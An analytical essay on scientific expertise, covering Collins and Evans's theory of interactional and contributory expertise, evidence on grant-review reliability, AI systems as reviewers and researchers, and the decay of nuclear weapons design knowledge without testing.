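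If expert leaders do better, the reason also affects how much of their advantage they would keep in another field. In Next Big Idea Club's *Credible*, Goodall argues that they set higher standards and attract good recruits because others can see that they have met those standards themselves. She mentions the Nobel Prize-winning geneticist Paul Nurse, who became head of the Francis Crick Institute, a biomedical research centre in London. A reputation like his impresses people well outside genetics. But if expert leaders succeed because they can tell for themselves when a colleague's work is going wrong, a leader from another field would lose much of the advantage. Nobody seems to have compared directors from inside and outside a field on similar projects, which would be the most direct test.

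### When experience misleads

The reviewer for Physics World complained that the 2007 book left referred expertise undeveloped and that the idea contradicts the book's claim that scientists have little authority outside their narrow specialties. That claim could only be true, the reviewer wrote, if general lessons learned in one science were worth nothing in another. Under the 2016 split, a scientist who has not learned the new field can still judge its people but has no special authority on its technical questions. This resolves part of the contradiction but goes a little too far, because some technical knowledge doesn't require immersion in the field. For example, a physicist who is good at statistics can see that a medical trial had too few patients to support its conclusion.

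Scientists can overestimate how much of their knowledge applies to other fields. Collins and Evans mention Peter Duesberg and Kary Mullis, whose views contributed to Mbeki's decision not to give antiretroviral drugs to pregnant women. They call both men Nobel laureates, though only Mullis had won the prize, and they treat the case as one of outdated expertise. That description fits Duesberg, who had been a leading researcher on the family of viruses that includes HIV. Mullis is a better example of someone misapplying expertise from another field. He won his prize for inventing a way to copy DNA, which laboratories use to measure how much HIV is in a patient's blood, but inventing it did not teach him what causes AIDS.

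Like Mullis, Barish had strong opinions about a field in which he had done no research. But his best judgements were about things his own field shared with LIGO's, such as lasers and coupled controls. He also spent years among LIGO's specialists, who could tell him when he was wrong and had good reason to, since they had to build what he decided on. Mullis, by contrast, did not have to treat patients or answer to the doctors who did.

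It also helps if people have learned how their earlier judgements of the same kind turned out. Project managers learn within a few years whether their estimates of cost and time were right. They get far less practice at picking the research that will matter most, and Barish and Sanders made mistakes at it even in particle physics. As a young man, Sanders turned down a place on an experiment that later won a Nobel Prize because it was "just the same old thing". His interviewer remarked that Barish had once grown bored with work at the Stanford accelerator that also won one. A record of finishing projects on time is therefore a reason to trust a manager's schedule in a new field, but hardly their opinion of which theory is correct.

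## How peer reviewers and grant panels judge work outside their specialty

Barish had years at LIGO in which specialists could correct him. A grant reviewer may have only a couple of weeks with an application and no chance to question the applicant. Collins says such reviewers will rarely have practised what they are judging, and he thinks they rely on interactional expertise instead.

The Physics World reviewer would rather have a physicist from another field as referee than a fluent sociologist. The reviewer thought that Collins and Evans overrated meetings and emails because sociologists study interaction. Scientists also spend time reading, calculating, analysing data and getting equipment to work.

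A funder could test these views by giving the same applications to scientists who work on the topic, scientists from other specialties, and fluent people who have never done research. It could then compare their scores with how the projects turned out, including any rejected projects that went ahead anyway. Nobody seems to have done this with fluent non-scientists. Researchers have compared scientists close to a topic with scientists further from it, which can show what closeness adds to scientific training but not whether fluency is enough without that training.

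### How close reviewers are to the work

Collins's "rarely" is too strong for some funders. Gallo, Sullivan and Glisson (2016), in *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, analysed 1,450 reviews of 725 biomedical applications, in which reviewers rated their own expertise on each application. About half said the application fell in their specific area of active research. Nearly all the others chose the next level down, meaning they could apply the proposed techniques with little difficulty. The organisers had recruited these reviewers because they matched the topic. If their self-ratings are roughly right, most had contributory expertise in the work or in something very similar.

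Collins's description fits large committees better. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research, uses committees of roughly 25 to 50 scientists, and each committee considers 40 to 80 applications at a meeting. A draft paper by the economist Danielle Li, *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (2013), describes the procedure. Up to three members assess each application in advance. The committee rejects the weakest third to half without discussion. For each remaining application, the members who assessed it present their opinions, the whole committee discusses it, and everyone votes.

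The final score is the average of all the votes, so most of it comes from people who were not assigned to the application. They rely heavily on what their colleagues tell them, much like the panel members at the National Science Foundation meetings Collins attended. NIH funds applications almost strictly in order of score until the money runs out, so a few votes from people outside the specialty can decide whether a project goes ahead.

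### How panels decide whom to follow

*Beyond blind faith* (Lamont, Mallard and Guetzkow, 2006) examines how panels reach decisions that their members consider fair. The researchers interviewed 81 panelists from five multidisciplinary fellowship competitions in the social sciences and humanities, and found that panels followed three rules. Under disciplinary sovereignty, members from a discipline have the main say over proposals in it. Under deference to expertise, members give way to whoever knows the topic best. Under methodological pluralism, they judge a proposal by the standards of its own field, so a historian's archival project should not lose marks for having no statistical tests.

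These rules give experts more influence than non-experts. The experts also try to convince their colleagues that their judgements are disinterested, which implies that the colleagues are watching for bias. A historian may not be able to check the economics behind an economist's praise for a proposal, but can notice whether the economist praises everything from the same school of thought. This is close to domain-specific discrimination, except that members of a mixed panel have to use it on colleagues from other disciplines.

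The interviews are good evidence of what panel members consider fair, but they can't show whether the rules lead to better choices. Deference also requires someone with the relevant expertise. Laudel points out in *Conclave in the Tower of Babel* that interdisciplinary research combines expertise in a new way, so it has no peers in the usual sense. A biologist and a computer scientist can each vouch for half of a proposal without either knowing whether the halves will work together.

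### Whether close reviewers are harsher, better informed or more biased

If the person closest to the topic has the most influence, it matters how that person's judgement differs from everyone else's. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues studied this in an experiment at a US medical school (*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, 2016). Li studied real NIH decisions (*Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, 2017). The table compares both studies with Gallo and colleagues' analysis.

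| | Boudreau and colleagues | Gallo and colleagues | Li |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they studied | 142 medical researchers, who each scored 15 of 150 short proposals | Two reviews of each of 725 applications | Committee decisions on almost 100,000 applications |
| Did reviewers know who had applied? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Who counted as close | Reviewers whose publications shared topic keywords with the proposal | Reviewers who rated their own expertise highly | Reviewers who had cited the applicant in the previous five years |
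| What close reviewers did | Gave lower scores, by about 1 point out of 10 across the full range of distance | Gave lower scores, by up to 0.84 points on a five-point scale | Made funding more likely |
| Measure of the work's quality | None | None | Later citations |

Boudreau and colleagues assigned proposals at random, so specialists' lower scores cannot be due to their receiving worse proposals. The researchers think specialists notice more faults. Scores rose steadily with the distance between a reviewer's specialty and the proposal, and the proposal's originality made no difference to this pattern. This is indirect evidence that specialists were not marking down their rivals, since the effect should then have been strongest for the closest reviewers, or for close proposals that were also very original.

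Gallo and colleagues found the same harshness when reviewers knew who had applied, though their evidence is weaker because the reviewers rated their own expertise. Finding faults in an application may make a reviewer feel more expert. Very few of these reviewers were far from the topic, and expertise explained only a small part of the variation in scores.

Neither study measured the quality of the work, so neither can show whether specialists were too strict or other reviewers too lenient. Li's study provides better evidence about accuracy because it follows what happened to the research. Many NIH applicants apply with nearly finished work and publish it even if the agency turns them down, so Li could match both rejected and successful applications to later papers and count the papers' citations. Li used only papers that came out too soon for the grant money to have affected them.

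Li separated knowledge from bias by asking who benefits when a close reviewer is on the committee. If close reviewers are simply biased towards their own area, both strong and weak applicants in that area should gain. If they are better informed, strong applicants should gain and weak ones should lose, because a close reviewer can tell them apart. Applicants whom many reviewers cite may be better scientists, so Li compared applicants who were cited by the same number of committee members but by different numbers of permanent members, who have more influence than temporary ones.

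Close reviewers were both better informed and more biased in favour of their own area, and their knowledge helped slightly more than their bias hurt. The American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017) reports Li's estimate that excluding them would lower the average quality of funded projects by about 3%. The estimate of how much better informed they are changed between versions of the work. In the 2013 draft, the link between quality and funding was over 50% stronger for applicants with a close reviewer, while Gallo and colleagues cite a 2015 version that puts the figure at 30%.

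Citations are also an imperfect measure of quality, because papers on popular subjects get more of them. A reviewer who favours work on a fashionable topic will look well informed by this measure even if that work is ordinary.

Close reviewers helped applicants in Li's study but gave lower scores in the other two. Knowing the applicant's name can't fully explain the difference, since Gallo's reviewers knew it too. A more likely reason is that Li measured a different kind of closeness. Someone who has cited an applicant knows that person's earlier work and probably thinks well of it, whereas someone who works on the same topic may not. Li's results also come from committees that had discussed the applications, while the other two studies used individual scores. Gallo and colleagues found that expertise affected senior reviewers' scores less, and suggest that these reviewers may give more weight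 to an applicant's record. Close reviewers therefore seem to use both technical knowledge, which makes them stricter about a proposal, and social knowledge, which can make them more generous to its author.

These results give the Physics World reviewer some support. Boudreau's distant reviewers were accomplished medical researchers, and their scores were no more scattered than those of specialists, whereas guessing might have produced more scatter. But their scores were higher, and they may all have missed the same faults. Their fields were also fairly close to the work they judged, since everyone worked in medical research. A physicist who referees a paper from another branch of physics may be in a similar position, but a sociologist who referees the same paper is not.

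### Proposals that are new to everyone

Boudreau and colleagues also measured each proposal's originality by how many of its pairs of topic keywords had never appeared together in the medical literature. A little originality raised scores, but the most original proposals received markedly lower ones. Specialists and reviewers further from the topic marked them down alike.

This fits the argument that people cannot judge work without the standards for what makes it good, because a truly new approach may need standards that nobody has yet. Boudreau and colleagues suggest that experts misread such proposals by applying what they know about older ones. They concede that very original projects might be worse on average, which their experiment can't rule out. If reviewers do undervalue originality, adding more reviewers won't help, because averaging their scores doesn't remove an error they all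 share.

### How much depends on who reviews

Reviewers often disagree about the same application. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) recreated the NIH's review process and had 43 reviewers assess the same 25 applications. They found no agreement about quality in either the scores or the written comments. The outcome seemed to depend more on the reviewer than on the research.

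Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, found that specialists disagreed with one another more than other reviewers did. They had predicted the opposite before analysing the data, which came from four Norwegian funders that had collected 134,991 reviews between 2013 and 2024. Specialists whom the funders had picked for their knowledge of the topic disagreed about 15% more than non-specialists who reviewed in similar depth, and the study's estimates imply that they disagreed about 10% more than ordinary panel members. Expertise may not be the cause, because the funders may have sent specialists the most difficult applications. The difference is also small, since reviewers' scores were on average only 0.57 points from the application's mean, on a scale from 1 to 7.

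That sounds like close agreement, but most applications get similar scores, so half a point can move one a long way up or down the ranking. Researchers therefore also calculate reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between applications. A reliability of 1 would mean that it makes no difference who reviews. For a single review, the Norwegian figures ranged from 0.18 to 0.29. Averaging several independent reviews helps, according to a standard formula in which *r* is the reliability of one review and *k* the number of reviews:

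Reliability of the average = *kr* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

At the Norwegian Cancer Society, where *r* was 0.29, four reviews give a reliability of 0.62 and eight give 0.77. Researchers often treat 0.75 as good. The other three funders would need between 9 and 14 reviewers per application to reach 0.75, but all four funders averaged fewer than five.

Suppose that a funder's reviews have a reliability of 0.50, the Research Council of Norway's figure. The funder receives 100 applications, can fund 15, and sends all 100 to two separate groups of reviewers. The groups' average scores would have a correlation of 0.50. If the scores follow a bell curve, only about 6 of the first group's 15 choices would also be among the second group's, so the other 9 applicants would lose their grants if the second group decided. Two random draws of 15 would have about 2 applicants in common, so the reviewers do much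 better than chance. If the funder used enough reviewers to reach a reliability of 0.75, the groups would agree on about 8 of the 15.

Reviewers disagree most about the top-scoring applications, where disagreement matters most. Gallo and colleagues found that, among applications with the best 15% of average scores, both reviewers had placed the application above the cut-off only about a third of the time. For the remaining 85%, the two reviewers agreed more than 80% of the time that the application fell short. Some agreement on rejections is to be expected, since most applications fall below any strict cut-off. Even so, an unlucky choice of reviewer is much more likely to hurt an applicant near the top than a lucky choice is to help one near the bottom.

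Researchers disagree about the cause. *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* (Hamilton, 2018) reports the view of the 43-reviewer study's team that each reviewer scored consistently, but reviewers differed in how they turned a number of weaknesses into a score. A funder could correct for differences in strictness by adjusting each reviewer's scores, but when Hesselberg and colleagues tried this with the Norwegian data, disagreement fell by only about 1.5%. Most of the disagreement came from how particular reviewers responded to particular applications, so training reviewers to use the scale in the same way would probably not help much.

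Low reliability can also mean that the applications are all about equally good. At the Foundation Dam, one of the Norwegian funders, reviewers' scores were closer together than at any of the others, but reliability was the lowest because the applications differed so little. *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review* (2024) describes earlier research that found reliabilities between 0.00 and 0.50, some of it based only on the top applications. A reanalysis that also included weak applications produced higher figures. Agreement can also be high in practice. Pina, Hren and Marušić (2015), in *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, found high agreement in a European Union fellowship programme that uses groups of about three experts. Reviewers can often separate good proposals from bad ones, but they have much more trouble choosing among the good ones, which is what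 a funder with little money needs them to do.

Even reliable scores might not predict good research. *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* reports a weak link between grants' scores and their later output. Productivity can be measured only for funded grants, and nearly all of those had good scores, so this too is mainly evidence about choices among strong applications.

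### What a panel adds

Discussion makes panel members agree, but not necessarily on the right answer. Carnes and Pier (2017), in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, report agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Individual reviewers started at 0.08. After discussion, members of the same panel reached 0.67, but agreement between different panels was −0.05, no better than chance. Members therefore learn very little from their own panel's agreement about whether another panel would have made the same decision.

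Reviewers also respond more strongly to criticism than to praise. *When Do Experts Listen to Other Experts?* describes experiments in which 369 evaluators from seven universities scored 97 projects and then saw other people's scores. They were more likely to lower their own score after seeing critical ones than to raise it after seeing favourable ones. Whether the other evaluators worked on similar topics made no measurable difference. If panel members behave the same way, one determined critic may harm a proposal's chances more than one enthusiast can improve them. This is useful when the critic has found a real fault, but it could add to the disadvantage of very original proposals.

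A panel's clearest benefit is that it provides several independent opinions, which the funder can average without holding a meeting. A panel also covers more specialties than one person can, so an application is more likely to reach a reviewer who understands it well. Li's results suggest that this reviewer's knowledge is worth having despite the bias that comes with it. In a meeting, the other members can question the reviewer and may notice favouritism that an average of written scores would hide. No study here measures how often they notice it.

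Reviewers therefore seem to use different kinds of expertise depending on how close they are to the work. Those who work on the topic use contributory expertise and what they know about the applicant. Those from neighbouring specialties probably combine some fluency in the field with referred expertise, such as a feel for whether an experiment is too ambitious. When the whole committee votes, members who know little about the topic have to rely mainly on what they know about their colleagues. Collins and colleagues describe committee members as primarily interactional experts, and Collins is right that people can make technical decisions by talking. But the people in these studies were almost all researchers, and nobody has shown that a panel would decide as well if its members had never done any research.

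### AI systems as reviewers

AI systems can now write a review of a paper or grant application in minutes. Comparing an AI system's scores with a single human reviewer's is a poor way to check it, because even a good AI reviewer could match that person poorly. Even if the AI perfectly predicted the average score of a very large group of reviewers, its correlation with one reviewer's scores would be only the square root of that reviewer's reliability, or between 0.42 and 0.54 for the four Norwegian funders.

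A close match with the average of many reviewers would be better evidence, but only that the AI's judgements resemble people's. An AI system trained on human reviews could also have learned to mark down very original proposals. Li's method is a stricter test because it compares judgements with the later results of both funded and rejected work. The test would need applications whose results were not in the AI's training data, since its judgements might otherwise draw on those results.

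Human reviewers who read an AI's review before writing their own may change their minds, as the evaluators did when they saw other people's scores. If they react to it as they would to a colleague's, a critical AI review will affect them more than a favourable one. The larger risk is that many reviewers will consult the same system. Averaging works because different people make different mistakes, and reviewers who have all read the same AI review are more likely to make the same ones. Their scores would then agree more closely, and a funder that measured only agreement would think its decisions had improved.

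## Whether AI systems have interactional or contributory expertise

An AI reviewer has read far more about a subject than anyone on a grant panel, but it has never worked in a laboratory or talked to the people there. Collins and Evans's theory ought to help us judge whether such a system understands the work, because the theory grew partly out of arguments about machines. When Collins and Evans searched their old computer files, they found the idea of interactional expertise in Collins's 1996 review of Hubert Dreyfus's book *What Computers Still Can't Do*, which is also the source of the talking lion cub. For years they had told audiences that the idea came entirely from Collins's fieldwork in the late 1990s. In 1990 Collins had already written that a Turing-type test suits computers because it checks whether a machine can fit into human conversation "without strain".

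The separation principle holds that a person can understand a practice through language alone. A large language model seems like a natural test of this because it has no body and learns mainly by predicting how passages continue in a large amount of text. In *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, Collins (2024) describes his approach as in one way compatible with recent AI, because he thinks language can replace much of practice. But he denies that learning from the Internet amounts to socialisation.

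### Why Collins thinks text is not enough

Collins divides socialisation into three stages. In the family, small children learn to speak and learn that a thing keeps its name, which he suggests is how they first grasp the idea of truth. At school they learn to write and pick up some technical concepts, and in an apprenticeship or higher education they learn the language of a specialty. A language model starts most of the way through the second stage and gets everything at once, including conspiracy theories.

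Collins attributes the shortcomings of AI systems to their lack of an upbringing rather than their lack of consciousness. To illustrate this, he imagines a newborn baby who can miraculously read but has only the Internet to learn from. The baby is conscious, but he thinks it would never form a stable picture of the world. Developers try to repair the same defect in their models by having people rank the models' answers, which Collins calls retrospective socialisation.

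His second argument is about new science. Collins and Thorne say that new knowledge starts as talk within small groups of experts who trust one another, and gets into print later, if at all. Their example is an early type of carbon dioxide laser. Scientists who built one from the circuit diagram naturally put its heavy capacitor on the bench, and the laser failed because the wire from the capacitor to the electrode was too long. Scientists who had spent time with a group that had a working laser copied its habit of mounting the capacitor upside down above the electrode, which kept the wire short, and they could do this without knowing why it mattered. Only later did it become widely known that a long wire has too much inductance.

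If Collins and Thorne are right, models should answer well where experts have settled a question in print and badly where experts are still discussing it. Models have enormous primary source knowledge, in the terms of Collins and Evans's table, and Collins and Thorne compare them to librarians. A second 2026 paper, which they wrote with Robert Evans and Paul Newbury, lists 13 kinds of weakness. Cardiff Metropolitan University's *New research identifies fundamental weaknesses in AI language models* (2026) highlights the "response imperative", a tendency to give an answer whether or not it has a reliable basis.

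Collins and Thorne count emails and text messages between people who already know each other as a continuation of conversation, so their argument depends less on speech than on a model's lack of admission to the group. They can imagine a model joining a community of physicists and picking up its talk as Collins did, but they think that, like him, it would still lack a general apprenticeship in physics. Their claim is therefore about how people train models at present, and it leaves open what a machine could learn.

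The view that AI models learn only from language is also incomplete as an account of present training. Developers now train models on problems whose answers a computer can check, and reinforce the attempts that succeed. This training is closer to practice than to conversation. A model trained this way is a less clean test of the separation principle than it seemed, because its abilities may not come from language alone.

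### The goat and the apocalypse

Collins and Thorne tested their account with a variation on the Monty Hall problem. In the original, a contestant chooses one of three boxes, knowing that one contains a car and the other two contain goats. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another box to reveal a goat. The contestant should then switch, because the first choice has a 1 in 3 chance of being right and the remaining box has a 2 in 3 chance.

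In 2023 Colin Fraser asked ChatGPT what to do in the Monty Hall problem if the doors were made of glass, and it recommended switching as usual, although the contestant could simply look. Later versions got this right. Collins and Thorne attribute the improvement to online discussion of the glass doors or to developers correcting the answer by hand. But Collins also tried a version in which the doors were opaque and the goats defecated on their way into the boxes, and ChatGPT handled it perfectly. He and Thorne admit that how it did so "remains a puzzle". Their explanation for the glass doors is hard to apply here, since it seems unlikely that anyone had already written about this version.

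Collins and Thorne then needed a puzzle that nobody had discussed. In late April 2025 they told 20 models that the survivors of an apocalypse were playing the game, and asked whether the contestant should switch. All 20 said yes. A few mentioned the apocalypse, but none considered that a survivor might want a goat, for milk or meat, more than a car. All ten people whose replies they counted raised that possibility. A contestant who wants a goat should usually stay with the first box, because it contains a goat two times out of three.

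The contrast is striking, but the comparison wasn't quite fair. Collins and Thorne explained the original problem and its solution to the people before asking the new question, which strongly hints that something has changed. They also rejected four of the 14 human replies. Two of those disputed the standard solution, one said only "yes", and one said not to change but gave no reason. The person who said "yes" may have been thinking exactly what the models' answers implied. The contestant's goal is also missing from the prompt, so the usual answer is more unimaginative than wrong.

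The models included GPT-4o, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are now several generations old. Collins and Thorne, whose paper appeared in April 2026, predicted that models would handle the puzzle within a year or two of publication, once people had discussed it. A rerun on the newest models would settle little, because Collins and Thorne could attribute any success to their own paper. A useful repeat would need an unpublished puzzle and the same instructions for people and machines.

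### Machines in the imitation game

Collins and Evans have another test for fluency, which machines can take. In an early example from 2023, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and colleagues further trained GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, on the writings of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Dennett answered ten philosophical questions, and the model answered each one four times. Twenty-five experts on Dennett's work then tried to pick his answer from the five. They succeeded 51% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing and the 80% the researchers had predicted.

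In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported a test closer to Turing's. Judges exchanged messages with a person and a machine for five minutes and then said which was the person. When the researchers told GPT-4.5 to adopt a particular human persona, judges chose it 73% of the time, more often than they chose the real person.

Neither result shows that a model is fluent in a specialty. The experts on Dennett could not ask follow-up questions, and the model was imitating an author whose books it had been trained on. Jones and Bergen's judges could ask what they liked, but they were ordinary people trying to tell a human from a machine. A stricter test would let gravitational-wave physicists question a model about current work, including what physicists in the field think of papers that nobody has criticised in print.

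Still, Collins counts his own success on fixed questions as real understanding. Collins and Thorne say that language models are "at worst" convincing zombies, and they decline to discuss whether the models understand anything. This is awkward for the theory, because Collins elsewhere defines understanding a practice as being able to answer questions about it as well as someone who has the experience. By that definition, a model that passed a demanding imitation game would understand the practice, however it had learned. If Collins excludes the model because nobody socialised it, passing the game is no longer enough, and judges would also have to know the player's history. Collins could defend this, since he and Evans classify expertise partly by how people acquire it, but it would remove much of the point of hiding the players from the judges.

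Interactional expertise is supposed to bring sound technical judgement, which researchers can test more directly. Anthropic built TASTE, a set of 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, and asked experienced researchers which proposal in each pair was better. It estimates that other researchers would agree with those verdicts 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's strong models, agreed with them 60% of the time. This fits Collins's view that practitioners share a sense of what is worth doing and that text conveys it imperfectly, though a model scores higher on such a test by agreeing with researchers even when they are wrong.

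### What AI has added to mathematics and computing

The evidence that AI systems have contributory expertise is much stronger. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, October 2026) gives faster methods for two standard problems in computer science. 3SUM is the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero, and APSP is the problem of finding the shortest route between every pair of points in a network. The textbook methods take about *n*² steps for *n* numbers and *n*³ steps for *n* points. In decades of trying, researchers had improved these methods so little that they hypothesized that no method could lower the exponents, and they used this hypothesis to argue that many other problems were hard too.

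The new exponents, 1.9992 and 2.9995, matter because they show that both hypotheses are false. For a list of a billion numbers, the first would save less than 2% of the steps even without the method's enormous overhead, so nobody will use it on a real list.

Alman and Vassilevska Williams credit the discovery to Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Earlier researchers had shown that both problems reduce to one about triangles in networks, which amounts to computing selected entries in the product of two long, thin tables of numbers. Claude's algorithm starts from a method that Don Coppersmith published in 1982, which splits a multiplication into a tree of smaller and smaller ones. The algorithm follows only the branches that lead to a wanted entry. This saves work only if the wanted entries share enough branches, and they do because of special properties of an identity that Arnold Schönhage published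 in 1981. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other identities and failed. After Claude's discovery, they simplified and strengthened the algorithm and worked out further consequences. *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (2026) builds on their paper.

This is hard to reconcile with Collins and Thorne's claim that models fail once a question goes beyond what people have written. The literature contained the question but not the answer, and most of what specialists had written suggested that no such answer existed. A system that only repeated the best-supported opinion in its training text would have said that 3SUM could not be solved this fast.

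It was not an isolated case. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released results on 372 open mathematical problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that the model attempted about 4,000 problems, and that 63% of the 372 results are full solutions and another 27% settle special cases. In December djbinder (2026), a writer on the forum LessWrong, reported in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* that AI systems, or people who relied heavily on them, had solved dozens of open problems in a few months, including the Riemann hypothesis. djbinder knows of no precedent in the history of science.

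Leech and colleagues count 78 counterexamples among OpenAI's 372 results, or 21%. Most of the rest are general proofs. The results therefore don't come mainly from finding counterexamples, which takes long searching more than insight.

Collins and colleagues could reply that people chose many of these problems, and that someone who solves a set of equations to order, without needing to know what the research is for, doesn't have contributory expertise. However, Claude's algorithm solves a lopsided version of the triangle problem, in which one group of points is much smaller than the other two. Few people had a reason to care about that version except that the famous problems reduce to it. Unless someone pointed Claude to it, finding the algorithm took some grasp of what the result would be useful for.

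Mathematics is also a special case because a mathematician's work is largely writing. Collins and colleagues had trouble classifying literary critics for the same reason. A system trained on text can practise mathematics in the medium it learned from, unlike physical tasks such as aligning a mirror. The newsletter essay *faking versus making* guesses that Collins's distinction matters less in mathematics, where a chain of logic leads from known results to new ones, than in fields where authorities disagree and accepted results later turn out to be false.

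### Choosing experiments

Experimental research is therefore a harder test, because the researcher has to decide what to try and what the outcome means. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this ability on eight unpublished problems in AI research, such as choosing training data for a language model. To separate judgement from programming, the person or model under test only proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a second AI system, the same for everyone, wrote and ran the code. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one specialised chip.

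Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each problem, and compared 20 models with the best human attempt. If an expert needs 40 hours of computing to reach a score and a model needs 20, the model is twice as efficient. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An average run cost $282, while an expert cost $9,123, most of which was salary.

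The comparison favours machines in one respect, because every problem came with a quick and reliable score. Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring from two models on four of the problems. The efficiency of the better model, Claude Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times, though with so few problems the drop could be due to chance. The experts had been able to see their scores, so 0.54 probably understates how the model would compare with people who also worked without them.

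Another weakness in the transcripts was that Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check the result. The best human attempts began by measuring how much results varied when nothing had changed, and later ignored improvements smaller than that.

Jaffe and Sherburn had another model sort 540 of the machines' final submissions by originality. Most of the better ones combined or altered published methods, and none contained a component that was new to the literature. None of the experts' submissions did either, so requiring invention would disqualify the experts as well as the machines, at least on these problems. This weakens the support that the finding might otherwise give Collins. The study did not test who would be better at choosing a problem.

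### Whether "hypernormal" science can explain the results

Collins and Thorne accept that machines could contribute, but only in fields close to what they call hypernormal science. In such a field, researchers agree so completely about assumptions and procedures that they have learned them all by the end of a PhD. Progress means solving large numbers of set puzzles, and is limited only by time and resources, "not by the need for creativity or the need to persuade others". Their example is molecular biology. In 2024 Collins had also named chemistry as a science where machines might overtake people.

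Mathematics easily meets the definition's first condition, since mathematicians agree about what counts as a proof at least as firmly as molecular biologists agree about procedures, but it does not meet the second. Specialists had decades to work on 3SUM, which should have been enough if the problem had needed only time and resources. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) writes of the "clever new ideas" in OpenAI's 372 papers. Roman Sauer, a mathematician quoted in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), found one of his favourite techniques in the solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart", and called both solutions deeply creative.

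Collins and Thorne could drop the second condition and say that machines contribute wherever experts agree on how to recognise success. That claim is consistent with the evidence so far, and the fall in TasteVal scores when the scoring was hidden slightly supports it. But they would concede that machines can do creative work, which is most of what their original claim ruled out. Alternatively, they could keep both conditions and say that mathematics must have been hypernormal all along, since machines have succeeded at it. No result could then count against them, because they would reclassify as hypernormal any field in which a machine made a discovery.

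They could avoid this by classifying fields in advance. Researchers could ask specialists in each field to judge the same recent papers independently, and measure how often they agree about which results are correct. If the theory is right, machines should contribute much less where agreement is low. AI safety research would be a good place to start, since Anthropic found it difficult to get researchers to agree about proposals. Collins should welcome such a test, because he says critics do a service by saying what machines will never do, even when they turn out to be wrong. He says Dreyfus's mistaken prediction that no computer would beat a chess grandmaster still helped people understand how the winning machines worked.

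Even if the term "hypernormal" is dropped, the results fit poorly with Collins and Evans's rule that every contributory expert also has interactional expertise. AI systems have settled questions that the specialists could not, but none of these studies has shown that the systems could take part competently in the specialists' private conversations.

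## Whether interactional expertise can survive without human practitioners

People who learn a field through talk need practitioners to talk to. If AI systems take over a specialty's work, those practitioners may retire without successors. Collins and Evans call interactional expertise on its own "parasitical", because they think a person's practice language "would atrophy, or become distorted" without regular contact with people who do the work.

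### Why talk might depend on practice

Collins and Evans argue from three premises that someone who has only a group's language depends on other people to keep up the practice. The first is that a group's language grows out of what its members do together. The second, the separation principle, is that an individual can learn to understand a practice from that language alone. The third is that a society, unlike an individual, has to keep using both its practices and its language, because neither can develop without the other.

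The conclusion depends mainly on the last premise, because a language that grew out of a practice might still outlive it. Collins and Evans give no evidence that it couldn't, and they say the idea needs philosophical and practical testing.

Goddiksen disputes the claim that practice languages are parasitic. Collins and Evans call the challenge unconvincing, but they reply only that classrooms do not teach the language of frontier research. That may be true, but it doesn't show that a language decays without practitioners. Teachers could pass a classroom language on to pupils who became teachers themselves. It might last for generations without any researchers, though nobody would then know how far it had drifted from the research it described.

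Collins's knowledge of gravitational waves went out of date because physicists had learned something new that he had not heard about. If they had all stopped working, there would have been no new findings for him to miss. In an abandoned field, the language would have to decay in some other way, for instance because people forgot things or nobody corrected their mistakes.

The claim therefore has different implications depending on who still does the work.

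| Situation | What Collins and Evans's claim implies |
|---|---|
| Nobody does the work any more | Fluency lasts for a while among people who learned from practitioners, then decays or becomes distorted |
| People still do the work, but machines do it better | Fluency survives as long as people keep exercising their own skill |
| Only machines do the work, and they explain it in human language | Fluency survives if talking with a machine can refresh it, and otherwise decays as if nobody did the work |

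### Nuclear weapons design after testing stops

In 1995 the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi published a study of what might happen to nuclear weapons design if countries stopped testing bombs. They interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of nuclear weapons laboratories, mostly at Los Alamos and Livermore in the United States. MacKenzie reprinted the study in *Knowing Machines* (1996).

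Designers simulate explosions with computer programs called codes. The codes only approximate what happens in a bomb, so a designer has to know which parts of the output to trust. Interviewees said that a newcomer with a physics background, working alongside senior designers, needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to learn the job fully. One designer tried to write down what he knew in a classified textbook but could not, because the knowledge was "too dynamic". Designers checked their judgement against nuclear tests, and considered a prediction pretty good if the bomb's measured energy was within 25% of it.

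The laboratories had already voluntarily stopped testing for three years, starting in 1958. Some senior staff left towards the end of this break. Interviewees recalled that the remaining designers came to trust the codes more and more, and one said that people began "to lose touch with reality". When testing resumed, an underground explosion showed that designers had badly underestimated the effects of ageing on tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that boosts a bomb's power. This cast doubt on many of the weapons they had built.

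If these memories are accurate, designers became more confident because there were no tests to contradict them. Someone who learned the field by listening to them would have picked up their confidence along with their vocabulary, and would have had no obvious way to tell that it was misplaced.

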